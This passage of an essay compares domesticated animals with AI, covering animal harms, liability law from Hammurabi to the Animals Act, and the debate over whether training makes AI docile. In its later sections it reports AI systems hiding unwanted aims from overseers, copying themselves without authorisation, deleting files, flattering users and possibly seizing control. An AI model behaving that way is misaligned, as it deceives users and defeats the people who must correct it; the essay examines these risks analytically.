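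| Loss of control over breeding | About 59,000 rabies deaths a year; US$2.5 billion a year from pigs in the United States | Modelled estimates | Many of the dogs have owners, and the pigs did no work |

The figures fit the claim that the largest harms came from obedient animals or from effects nobody was watching, not from revolt. Disease is the clearest example. Even if only a small share of measles deaths traces back to working cattle, those deaths outnumber any plausible count of people killed by runaway horses and angry elephants.

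The claim is less secure for conquest, because accidents add up. If all 1.6 billion people alive in 1900 had faced New York's death rate from horses, about 93,000 would have died each year, or 9 million in a century. That is surely too high, since most people lived among far fewer horses, but people have worked with horses for four thousand years or more. Over that time, accidents could rival the toll of a great conquest. Obedient horses could do far more harm at once than runaway horses, because an army riding them could destroy a city in a week.

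The comparison also understates the relative harm of disobedience in two ways. It attributes every death in a cavalry war to the horse, although some of those wars would have been fought on foot. It also counts only the deaths from disobedience that still occurred after people had castrated the males, bred from the calm animals, trained them and killed the dangerous ones. A city full of untrained stallions would have had many more than 200 deaths.

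### How an animal's body limits the harm

Even a determined animal gets tired, which limits the damage it can do. A horse can gallop for a few miles before it has to slow down, and the Mongols kept up their pace only because each man brought several horses and switched between them.

Those horses also needed pasture, and the historian Denis Sinor calculated that the Hungarian plain could feed the horses of fewer than 70,000 Mongol riders. The Mongols left Hungary suddenly in 1242. *Climatic and environmental aspects of the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary in 1242* (Büntgen and Di Cosmo, 2016) suggests that one reason was a wet spring, which turned pasture into marsh. *Climate of doubt* (Pinke and colleagues, 2017) replies that wet weather should have produced more fodder and that the Cumans, another nomadic people, later settled on the same floodplains. *Reply to ‘Climate of doubt’*, by Büntgen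 and Di Cosmo, answers that extra rain helps a dry steppe but not land where the water table is already high. The cause of the withdrawal remains unsettled, but both sides assume that a mounted army depends on grass.

Slow reproduction also limits the harm. Horses breed slowly, so people have years to respond to a feral herd, though they often don't use that time well. Pigs are much harder to control, in large part because they multiply much faster.

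Animals also can't coordinate at a distance. A frightened horse can alarm others that see, hear or smell it, but horses in New York can't arrange anything with horses in Chicago. Their riders could coordinate, so obedient horses could do harm on a scale that disobedient ones never could. Mongol commanders, for example, sent messengers between columns many days apart and brought them together for battle, so tens of thousands of horses served one plan that none of them knew about.

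In the autumn of 1872, an equine influenza broke out near Toronto and spread over most of North America within months. Few horses died, but so many were too sick to work that streetcars stopped and goods piled up at the docks. When a great fire struck Boston that November, firemen had to drag some of their engines by hand.

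## Who answers in law for what an animal does

An ox that gores a passer-by can't pay the victim's family, so either a person pays or the family bears the loss. Lawmakers have dealt with this case for nearly four thousand years. In *The Goring Ox in Near Eastern Laws*, Yaron (1966) traces the case through sources spanning some two thousand years and argues that some of the rules are directly connected.

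### Warning the owner

Under the laws of Eshnunna, a city east of the Tigris that Hammurabi of Babylon later conquered, the owner of an ox known to gore owed 40 shekels of silver if the ward authorities had warned him, he failed to guard the ox, and it killed a man. If it killed a slave, he owed 15 shekels. A hired labourer earned about one shekel a month. The same rules applied to vicious dogs.

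Hammurabi's laws, from the eighteenth century BCE, also cover an ox's first attack. If an ox gores a man to death in the street, there is "no claim", in the translation by Wright (2019) in *How Exodus Revises the Laws of Hammurabi*. But if the district has told the owner that his ox habitually gores, and he has neither filed its horns nor controlled it, he owes 30 shekels, or 20 if the victim was a slave.

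Exodus 21 has the same two cases in the same order. After a first killing, people stoned the ox and could not eat its flesh, but the owner was not liable. If he had ignored a warning, he too could be put to death, unless he paid a ransom. Wright thinks the biblical author reworked Hammurabi's text directly, probably between 740 and 640 BCE. Most scholars see only a distant relationship between the two texts. The stoning was new, and *The Goring Ox Again* (1974) notes that it applied whatever the victim's status.

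The owner's duty rises after a warning because he now knows of the danger and can do something about it. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this kind of reasoning in 1947. A person is careless if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of a precaution, $P$ is the chance of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an ordinary ox has one chance in 10,000 of killing someone in a year. At 40 shekels a death, the expected loss is 0.004 shekels, which would not justify much trouble. If a known gorer has one chance in 20, the expected loss is two shekels, and filing its horns is probably worth the effort. An official warning also solves a problem of proof, because the family needs to show only that the district told the owner, and not what he privately believed about his ox.

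St. Mary's University's *The Goring Ox* compares penalties that show how seriously lawmakers took the owner's failure. At Eshnunna and in Babylon, the ox's owner owed exactly as much as a man who had killed someone in a brawl. Eshnunna's laws treated a neglected wall more severely. If the ward authorities had warned the wall's owner and it then fell and killed a man, the owner faced a capital case before the king. The laws don't explain the difference. Perhaps the wall's owner seemed more to blame because a wall does nothing by itself, whereas an ox can surprise even a fairly careful owner.

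### Paying for the damage or handing over the animal

Under *The Twelve Tables*, Rome's first written laws, from about 450 BCE, the owner of a four-footed animal that caused damage had to pay for the damage or surrender the animal, even if the owner had received no earlier warning about it. Klausberger (2011), in *Vom Tierdelikt zur Gefährdungshaftung*, suggests that the earliest Romans may have seen the animal itself as the wrongdoer. Moving the liability to the owner eventually led to modern strict liability, under which a person pays for harm without having been at fault.

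The option of surrender capped what the owner could lose. If $D$ is the damage and $V$ is the value of the animal, a sensible owner's loss was

$$\min(D, V)$$

An owner whose ox was worth 500 coins would pay for damage of 200, but if the damage was 3,000 he would hand over the ox, leaving the victim 2,500 short. This cap on liability protected a farmer from ruin by an accident he could not have foreseen. It also gave the victim of a poor farmer something to collect, since a farmer without money could still hand over the ox. When an ox injured a free man, the man could claim his medical costs and lost earnings but nothing for disfigurement, because jurists held that a free person's body could not be valued in money.

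Jurists also considered which animal had attacked first. Yaron quotes Quintus Mucius as saying that if two bulls fought and the one that attacked first was killed, its owner had no claim. If a person had caused the harm through carelessness, for instance by overloading a mule, the victim sued that person under a different law.

This system did not fully cover wild animals. A captive bear that escaped no longer belonged to anyone, so its victim had no owner to sue. Magistrates partly fixed this with a rule against keeping dogs and dangerous beasts where people commonly passed. The penalty was 200 gold coins for the death of a free person, a sum at the judge's discretion for an injury, and double the loss for other damage. People were liable under the rule for having kept the animal in such a place, even if they no longer owned it after it escaped.

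### Wild and domestic species in the common law

English judges made an owner's liability depend largely on the animal's species. Someone who kept a wild animal such as a lion was strictly liable for the harm it did. The owner of an ox or a dog was strictly liable only if he knew that this particular animal was dangerous, although he could still be liable for carelessness. Lawyers call the rule for domestic animals the "one free bite" rule. Many American states have abolished it for dogs and make the owner pay for the first bite.

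The distinction makes sense because the two rules encourage different behaviour. A person who is liable only for carelessness will take reasonable care to control his lion, but that rule gives him no reason to ask whether he should keep a lion at all. Strict liability makes him count all the harm it does as a cost of keeping it. Farmers needed oxen, and most of their neighbours kept some too. Because they exposed each other to similar risks, they had less reason to demand payment for every accident.

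Courts judged how dangerous an animal was by its species, not its individual temperament. In a 1957 case, a small dog frightened one of a circus's trained Burmese elephants, which knocked down a booth and injured the people inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus strictly liable, as if it had let a wild elephant loose in the funfair. The rule was harsh when applied to a well-trained elephant, but it spared courts from assessing each animal's temperament. It also suits elephants because people never domesticated the species.

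| Rule | First fatal goring | After the owner knows of the danger | The ox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eshnunna | No provision | Owner pays 40 shekels | No provision |
| Hammurabi | No claim | Owner pays 30 shekels | No provision |
| Exodus 21 | Owner not liable | Owner dies or pays a ransom | Stoned |
| Twelve Tables | Owner pays or surrenders the ox | Same | Goes to the victim's side if surrendered |
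| English common law | Owner liable only if careless | Owner strictly liable | Forfeit to the Crown until 1846 |

The forfeited ox was called a deodand, and the rule covered objects as well as animals. In the 1840s coroners' juries began to impose large deodands on railway locomotives that had killed people. The old rule had suited carts and oxen, but it had become a clumsy way to deal with railway companies. Parliament abolished it in 1846 and gave bereaved families a right to sue those at fault.

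### Animals on trial

From the thirteenth century to the eighteenth, some European courts put the animals themselves on trial. Secular courts hanged pigs that had killed children. Church courts tried rats, locusts and weevils, sometimes with a defence lawyer, and ordered them to leave or cursed them.

Scholars disagree about what the trials were for. The historian Esther Cohen connects them with a belief that human justice extended over all creation. J. J. Finkelstein, who studied the Mesopotamian laws, similarly explained that Exodus had an ox stoned for killing a person because it had upset the order that placed people above animals. The economist Peter Leeson argues instead that the church trials strengthened people's belief in the Church's punishments and so encouraged them to pay their tithes. Compensating a victim was not the purpose in any of these accounts.

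### Proposals to treat machines like animals

In 2009 the roboticists Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed that the law treat robots like domestic animals, which act on their own but whose owners are legally responsible for what they do. Kelley and colleagues later added a comparison with dangerous dogs to justify restricting or banning some robots.

Darling's *The New Breed* has a chapter on responsibility for autonomous decisions. In a 2021 Science Friday interview, *Why Oxen Were The Original Robots*, Darling argues that people who compare robots with humans slip into blaming the robot, as medieval courts blamed pigs, while those who compare a self-driving car with a horse look for a responsible person. Darling also worries that the blame will fall on a driver who was told to watch the road constantly while the car did 99 per cent of the work.

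The comparison with animals is useful against the idea of punishing machines, but Darling oversimplifies the history. Darling says that people have always found ways to hold someone responsible when an ox unexpectedly gores a passer-by, but under Hammurabi's laws and Exodus the owner paid nothing in that case. Darling also wants to look to the manufacturer and the trainer, whereas the old rules put any liability on the owner and none on whoever had bred the ox. The animal precedent is therefore a better argument for holding the people who use AI agents liable than for holding the companies that build them liable.

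The philosopher Luise Müller, who argues for "domesticating" AI, concludes that people alone remain responsible for what it does. Müller accepts that this may make some AI agents too costly to keep, as it does some dangerous animals.

Lawyers have since developed versions of the idea in more detail. In *The First Byte Rule*, Nichols (2023) proposes applying the rules for animals, especially dogs, to AI so that businesses could predict their liability and courts would have precedents. In *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (Harvard Gazette, 2026), the Harvard lecturer Jordi Weinstock sorts AI agents by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them. An Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount is a Pomeranian, because it did little harm and had an obvious owner. Military AI is a pitbull. An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected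 its code is a fox, and one that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and has no apparent owner is a wolf.

Weinstock expects true wolves to arise when agents give orders to other agents through so many layers that nobody can trace the harm back to a person. There could also be strays, which keep running after their users have forgotten them. A bank's website could require the equivalent of a dog collar by refusing entry to any agent that did not identify its owner. This would help with strays and with owners who hide, but it would not stop an agent that gets in through a security flaw and steals.

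*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting England's Animals Act 1971, which replaced the old common-law rules, to AI agents. The user would be the agent's "keeper" and would be strictly liable for an agent known to be dangerous, for instance because it lacked safeguards. The paper raises the objection that a user can't know about a danger that has never shown itself. But the Act requires such knowledge only for animals that do not belong to a dangerous species, so a lion's keeper is liable even for its first attack. Parliament could remove the objection for certain agents by treating them like a dangerous species, but it would have to decide which agents to include.

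Anat Lior favours that approach, though she admits that the view is unpopular. In *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Insurance Business), she compares an AI agent to an escaped tiger, whose owner pays however careful he was. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) argues against applying the lion tamer's standard to all AI. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would rather extend negligence law. Herbosch, in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), thinks that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people assume, which would make the animal comparison largely unnecessary.

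For now, American courts are applying existing law to AI. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging harms including wrongful death. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers unless the law changes.

### Many makers and users

An ox usually had one owner, but an AI agent may run on one company's model inside another company's software, follow a user's instructions and use services from several more firms. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes how such agents keep memories between sessions, act on a schedule and send messages for their users, which produces long and partly opaque chains of causes.

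The contrast between an animal with one keeper and an AI system with several companies behind it is real but easy to overstate. People also hired and borrowed oxen, and both Hammurabi's laws and Exodus have rules about hired animals. The Animals Act makes anyone who owns an animal or has it in their possession liable, so one animal can have two keepers. A court could likewise let a victim claim the full amount from any company behind an AI system and leave the companies to divide the cost by contract.

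The share each party should pay depends on how well it can prevent the harm. A farmer could file his ox's horns, but the user of an AI agent can't retrain the model. Pearson (2026), in *Whodunit?*, would shield end users from negligence claims because models are unpredictable and change quickly. That protection seems right for someone who gives an ordinary instruction, but less so for a user who removes the safeguards or gives an untested agent access to a bank account.

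Other legal doctrines can fill some of the gaps. Employers already pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) says it is plausible to extend this to AI agents. Lior's *Holding AI Accountable* (2024) discusses market-share liability, which American courts developed for a drug when victims could not tell which company's pills had harmed them. Each maker paid a share of the damages in proportion to its sales. This worked because the pills were identical. AI models differ in how safe they are, so the rule would make careful developers pay for harm caused by careless ones.

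In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose putting AI agents inside registered companies called "A-corps". The human owners' losses would be capped at the value of their stake, much as a Roman owner's were capped at the value of his ox. The cap has the same weakness, because an owner could put a dangerous agent in a company with almost no assets. Arbel and colleagues reply that existing law can sometimes hold owners liable beyond the cap, and that experience may justify making them liable for more.

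### A dangerous tendency in a system that changes

A warning that an ox has gored someone is still useful months later because the ox is the same animal. A developer may replace an AI model several times in that period, and an update can remove a dangerous tendency or introduce one. An agent may also behave badly only with certain tools or instructions. This makes it hard to say what the user should have known.

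In 2003 the House of Lords decided an English case about horses that had panicked, broken out of their field and collided with a car. The keepers had not been careless, and the horses had no record of bolting. By three votes to two, the judges still held the keepers strictly liable, because horses are known to behave this way when badly frightened. On that reasoning, a keeper can be liable for a tendency that the whole species shows only in particular circumstances. If tests showed that a family of AI models tended to delete files when a task was blocked, a court could treat the tendency as known even if the latest version had never done it.

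Warnings can also be more useful for AI than for animals, because a failure in one copy of a model is evidence about every copy of that version, while one goring is little evidence about other oxen. Eshnunna's ward authorities told one owner about one ox, but a regulator could notify every user of a model at once. A rule that requires knowledge of the danger would still give nothing to the victim of the first serious failure of a new kind, whereas strict liability would cover that failure.

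### Harm too large to pay for

A company can pay for damage only up to the limit of its wealth and insurance, much as Roman law capped an owner's liability at the value of the ox. Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion, and its system has one chance in 1,000 each year of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the expected payment is only $50 million. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the developer a reason to spend only about a hundredth of what prevention would be worth. If the harm killed most people, the expected payment could be even lower, because there might be no one left to bring a lawsuit.

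*Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) compares abandoned AI-controlled machines to the Burmese pythons of the Florida Everglades. Pet owners or breeders probably released a small number of the snakes before 1985, and nobody can identify those people or make them pay for the collapse of the area's mammals. The paper discusses licences for makers and owners, tags, kill switches and bounties. These measures are meant to prevent harm or limit it, and they don't depend on a defendant who can pay.

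The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that when an AI system causes a harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, courts should add damages for the risk of that catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk in advance, since a catastrophe could leave it without money or leave no courts to hear the case. But judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened, which they are poorly placed to do.

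Animal law has long combined liability for harm with rules meant to prevent it. England's Charter of the Forest of 1217, which Weinstock recommends as a model, required dog owners in certain forest districts to have three claws cut from each dog's forefoot to keep it from chasing the king's deer. An owner who had not done so paid three shillings, whether or not the dog had touched a deer. Since 1976, anyone in Britain who wants to keep a lion at home has needed insurance against the harm it might do and a licence from the local council, which can refuse one.

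## The argument that AI can be made docile as animals were

A farmer had less need of the courts if he kept a quiet ox. Several AI researchers have argued that developers can get quiet AI in much the same way, by deliberately doing to AI systems what breeders did to animals. The argument has three premises:

1. People bred animals for docility, and the animals became docile.
2. Training an AI system resembles breeding more than it resembles natural selection, because trainers choose what to reward and the environment in which the system learns.
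3. Docility lasts as ability grows.

If all of these are true, people can make AI docile.

Docility in animals includes low fear of people, but it is unclear what fear would mean in an AI system. Accepting direction, which AI researchers call corrigibility, is the part of docility that carries over best. A corrigible system lets people correct it, retrain it and switch it off.

### How gradient descent works

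A language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody sets these by hand. Developers start with random weights, give the network an example, measure how wrong its output is, and change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This is gradient descent. For a single weight $w$, the rule is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dw}$$

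The loss $L$ measures the error. The slope $dL/dw$ is how fast the loss rises as $w$ rises, and $\eta$ sets the step size.

A toy network multiplies its input by a weight, $w$. The weight starts at 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The output is 2, so the loss (the error squared) is 16. The slope of the loss is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2, or −16, so raising $w$ lowers the loss. With the learning rate $\eta$ at 0.05, $w$ rises to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes $w$ to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. After many steps $w$ settles at 3. A real network does this for all its weights at once, over an enormous number of examples.

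In most of the examples, the network has to predict the next word of a text. Developers then train the model on conversations and tasks, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and gradient descent changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A developer who wanted a docile model would give high scores for accepting correction.

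Gradient descent usually adjusts one network directly, without selecting among rivals, so training an AI is not literally breeding. Developers come closer to breeding when they train several versions of a model and release the one that does best in their tests. The comparison therefore depends less on the mechanism than on who decides what counts as success.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument began as a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Yudkowsky compares gradient descent with natural selection. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, yet people don't have that as their goal. They have hundreds of smaller goals, such as sex and rich food, which used to lead to descendants. He infers that training a system hard enough to do something may produce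 a generally intelligent system that does it without having it as a goal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares devoted a chapter of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to this comparison. Their stock example is contraception, which lets people satisfy the desire for sex that natural selection gave them without having children.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied in 2018 that evolution had never been aimed at solving this problem. A developer who wanted an AI to care about something could train it in situations where that aim conflicted with others, and in situations where nobody seemed to be watching. He thought training an AI to be corrigible was much closer to breeding an animal for docility than to making a species care about one precise goal. He saw a reasonable chance that people could already breed "a race of docile superhumans" with quite basic methods.

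Christiano (2022) restated the point four years later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls animal breeding a better analogy than natural selection and says that it suggests a much more tentative conclusion than Yudkowsky's. He expects that humans bred for friendliness and corrigibility would quite likely be friendly and corrigible across the present range of human behaviour. If the cleverest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only far beyond present human abilities. In the same essay, he says there is a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity.

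The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra had likened training AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but maul its keeper as an adult. In 2024, Matthew Barnett asked why a golden retriever wouldn't have been an equally valid choice. He was objecting that people pick whichever animal suits their conclusion, and he wanted them to stop relying on analogies, including the claim that AI is like a golden retriever. When a critic called golden retrievers the more selective example, he answered that researchers don't breed chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas gradient descent does select AI systems for it.

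*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the fullest version of this argument. Breeders control the conditions in which their animals live, and developers control what a model reads and which tasks it practises. The essay argues that Yudkowsky and Soares therefore apply the wrong test. People chose dogs for how they behaved in human company, so how well dogs behave towards people is a better test than whether they want to maximise their number of descendants. Most breeds do well on that test, because they hardly ever attack anyone unprovoked.

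### How far the animals support it

The Siberian foxes are strong evidence that selection can make animals docile, and ancient horse genomes suggest that this also happened outside the laboratory. But dogs, horses and foxes are a biased sample, because people have domesticated only a tiny share of the world's species. Barnett himself says an analogy can support a prediction only if someone first collects all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones.

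How much the failures matter depends on their causes. Belyaev's otters mostly failed to breed in captivity, but software doesn't have this problem because a developer can make as many exact copies of a model as necessary. A species that bred freely but stayed just as fierce under strict selection would be much stronger evidence against the argument. In the experiments with foxes, rats and junglefowl, however, temperament did respond to selection.

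Breeding mostly left working animals' underlying reactions in place, so the evidence supports docility only in conditions fairly close to those in which people selected them for breeding.

### Why training resembles breeding

AI trainers have more control than breeders did. A breeder has to wait for a useful difference to appear and then spread it through the population over generations, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to adjust every weight after each batch of examples. The LessWrong essay adds that a dog's genes contain nothing like the concept of what people want from a companion. A language model has learned that concept from text and can describe it in detail, so a trainer can try to connect the model's behaviour to a concept it already represents. The essay accepts that a model can understand what people want without acting on it.

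Natural selection also has problems as a guide to AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that the animals in one generation together take many billions of learning steps, and that what they learned disappears when they die. Natural selection then slightly shifts the balance of inherited traits. Pope also argues that each person learns afresh in the modern world, with rewards and surprises shaping behaviour throughout life, so modern people are not a system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another. On that view, the use of contraception shows that different upbringings produce different people, and is weaker evidence that a trained system will depart from its training in new surroundings.

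One critic defended the older comparison with natural selection by matching a model's weights with genes rather than with what a person learns in a lifetime. Genes stay fixed while a person learns, much as most of a model stays fixed while developers make small adjustments to it. This is a fair reply, and it shows that the comparison depends heavily on which parts of the two processes one matches. But breeding is clearly the better comparison for who sets the target, because AI developers can check a model and retrain it, whereas nobody checked whether people still wanted what natural selection had favoured.

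### Traits that nobody checks

In 2025 a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book asked what MIRI said about breeding, since a sound argument from breeding would undermine the book's chapter on natural selection. A MIRI staff member replied, noting that he spoke only for himself and was not a technical researcher.

His main example was the tiger. Its coat looks bright orange to people but hides it from its prey, which have trouble telling orange from green. Natural selection improved the camouflage only as far as the prey could see the difference, so the coat could end up a colour that stands out to anyone else. He expects AI trainers to have the same problem, because training improves the behaviour they check while everything else can vary. This caused breeders fewer problems because they started with a familiar animal, whose offspring differed from it in fairly predictable ways, whereas AI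 developers start with random weights. Even so, he added, the people who bred pugs also gave them breathing problems.

Geneticists have an equation for such side effects. Russell Lande's 1979 version of the breeder's equation, for several traits at once, is

$$\Delta\bar{z} = G\beta$$

Here $\Delta\bar{z}$ lists how far the average of each trait moves in a generation, and $\beta$ lists how strongly the breeder selects on each one. The table $G$ records how much heritable variation each trait has and how far the traits vary together for genetic reasons. If a breeder selects only for docility (trait 1) and ignores trait 2, the changes are

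$$\Delta\bar{z}_1 = G_{11}\,\beta_1 \qquad\qquad \Delta\bar{z}_2 = G_{21}\,\beta_1$$

With the fox figures of 0.35 for $G_{11}$ and 1.73 for $\beta_1$, docility rises by about 0.6 standard deviations a generation. If $G_{21}$ is 0.1, a number chosen only for illustration, the ignored trait moves by 0.17 standard deviations a generation, or about 1.7 over ten generations.

A fox breeder can estimate $G$ by comparing relatives, but nobody has an equivalent table for neural networks that shows which other behaviours will change when trainers reward one. The side effects can be large. Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, a result known as emergent misalignment. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* acknowledges that people don't usually change their values so abruptly after a few rewards.

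A reviewer of Christiano's essay raised a related objection, that breeding friendly humans might be easy because friendly humans already exist, whereas nobody has yet seen an aligned superhuman AI. The objection is weaker than it looks, because selection can produce traits outside the range it starts with; foxes, for example, began to lick people as dogs do. But the fox breeders could recognise friendliness, and people may find it harder to recognise alignment in a system that knows much more than they do.

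### Simple rules and wrong rules

The critic who had raised the breeding argument thought that the reply left out how neural networks generalise. The MIRI staff member had stressed that very many different systems could pass the same tests, most of them unlike what the developers had in mind. But training doesn't pick among those systems at random. Far more settings of the weights produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so gradient descent is more likely to find a simple one. A rough way to write this is

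$$P(f) \propto 2^{-K(f)}$$

where $P(f)$ is the chance of ending up with rule $f$, among the rules that fit the training data, and $K(f)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule. A rule that takes ten more bits to describe is about a thousand times less likely. Strange rules may be very numerous, but this alone is no reason to expect one.

The simplest rule that fits the training can still be the wrong one. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner for cues. A model might likewise learn to do whatever its scorer will approve of instead of what people want. Both rules lead to the same behavior wherever the scorer makes no mistakes, so training on those cases can't favor one over the other.

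Trainers can fix this if they have examples on which the two rules disagree and know the right answers. Christiano proposed this approach in 2018, and AI developers have far more scope for it than any breeder had. The critic noted that developers can specify billions of pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and invited readers to imagine breeding a dog to speak perfect English.

The MIRI staff member accepted that the bias towards simplicity exists but thought it too weak to rely on. He wanted developers to show that they had covered every trait that matters. The critic, who also considers the danger grave, replied that the hard part is knowing which data to choose. That seems right, and it changes what the breeding comparison can support, because trainers have much finer control than breeders over the traits they think to check but know less about what they have left out.

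### Animals that follow rules without understanding them

Luise Müller argues for "domesticating" AI instead of building the "moral machines" some other philosophers want, which would make moral decisions as people do. She thinks moral machines are the wrong goal and that dogs show why they are unnecessary. A dog can learn not to bite the postman without understanding why biting him would be wrong. It obeys out of training and habit, and can still live safely among people.

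She calls this moral competence. Moral agency includes the ability to ask whether a rule is good and to help change it. On her account, AI agents need only competence, while people write the rules and answer for the results. The rules should depend on the kind of agent, its relationship with its users and the setting. For example, a robot that cares for people with dementia needs tighter rules than one in a factory, because its users depend on it and can't easily protect themselves.

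Müller's argument requires AI agents to share some of a dog's limitations, though it doesn't require gradient descent to work like breeding. Writing when GPT-3 counted as a new generation of language model, she described AI agents as able to operate only in a limited domain and cited the view that large language models don't understand language. Neither description fits today's systems well. One general-purpose model can write software, explain a medical scan and discuss the ethics of both, and it is hard to explain that range without accepting that the model has some understanding.

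Müller's claim that AI can't step back and judge a moral rule is harder to assess. Current models readily criticise rules, including the ones their developers give them. She could reply that they only reproduce a trained pattern and don't act for moral reasons. Their behaviour can't settle this, because a moral agent and a good imitation of one would say much the same things.

For safety, though, an AI agent's ability to analyse a rule may matter more than whether it is a moral agent, because it can use that ability to find cases the rule doesn't cover. A dog that learns to leave postmen alone won't look for exceptions. Müller's distinction is still a good reason to hold people responsible for what AI does, but it is a much weaker reason to expect that a dog's kind of obedience will be enough to make a far more capable system safe.

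### Who controls reproduction

Some researchers think that natural selection will shape AI whatever its developers intend. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases this claim on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, some must leave more descendants than others, and descendants must resemble their parents. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions, and he expects them to be selfish because natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures.

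Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that dogs meet the same conditions. People often killed dogs that attacked them, or kept those dogs from breeding, and dogs became meek as a result. Boudry and Friederich argue that domestication depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated while people decide which members reproduce, and feral once it reproduces without human control. By this test AI is domesticated, because developers decide which models to build, copy and release. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild.

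Hendrycks had already rejected this distinction. He argues that competitive pressure, rather than what people would ideally want, determines which AI they select, so he counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also reward safety. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers avoided dangerous airlines and regulators set standards. They concede that AI is a harder case, because it has so many uses and even its makers can't fully explain how it works. Early breeders couldn't explain heredity either, and some of the potatoes they bred were poisonous.

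Hendrycks is right that control over reproduction does little good if the people in control reward the wrong thing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives an example, although it sides with Boudry and Friederich. It argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive rather than domineering, but that submissive systems flatter their users and can push people with unrealistic beliefs towards more extreme ones. This flattery is a kind of docility, like that of a guide dog that would step into traffic whenever its handler insisted.

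Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to be vicious. An army could select AI systems for how well they kill, and those systems would still be domesticated because the army would decide which ones to copy.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether an AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfish aims and act docile. They object that this AI would have to be selfish already, so the argument comes close to assuming what it is supposed to prove. If the selfishness instead built up slowly over many generations of AI, as a Darwinian explanation requires, designers would have many chances to notice it and select against it. Boudry and Friederich have seen no convincing reason why designers would keep failing to do so.

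This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it covers only deception that evolves. An AI could acquire an unwanted aim by accident in training, as Hans acquired the wrong rule. People who discovered the aim would probably train it away, and the AI can't achieve an aim it no longer has. If it could see this, it would have a reason to hide the aim, even without an evolved instinct for survival. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave this kind of reasoning, known as instrumental convergence, outside their paper, and they acknowledge that other catastrophes from deceptive AI remain possible. Their argument weakens one reason to expect selfish AI, but it doesn't show that AI will be docile.

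### Selecting on outward behaviour

The dispute continued in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Viktor Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without such control. Viktor Müller is a biologist who studies the evolution of viruses, not the philosopher of the same surname. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry notes that he and Friederich had already drawn much the same line between domestication and blind evolution. Both sides think that AI systems competing and reproducing without human control would be dangerous, but Boudry thinks such systems are further off.

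Viktor Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point to experiments in which AI systems have copied themselves without authorisation. They also argue that breeding AI could go wrong even under full human control, because developers can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, and their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that breeders always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by how the dogs looked and behaved, with no knowledge of genes. This is true, but a breeder could live with rare failures because one vicious dog can attack only the people near it. Widely used software is less forgiving. If a system fails catastrophically with probability $p$ on each use, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean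 record leaves plausible at the usual 95 per cent level:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that would mean 300 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same in use as in tests, which a deceptive system would not do.

Boudry denies that AI systems really deceive anyone. A moth with false eyes on its wings benefits from fooling a bird because its genes spread. In Boudry's view, a deployed language model gains nothing, and its "goals" are narrow targets with no sense of self behind them. A reader of the essay objected that AI agents now pursue goals over longer and longer periods. Boudry may be right about the biology, but the distinction offers little protection. If an agent gives its user false information because this helps it complete a task, the user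 is misled whether or not the agent has interests of its own.

### Docility in systems more capable than people

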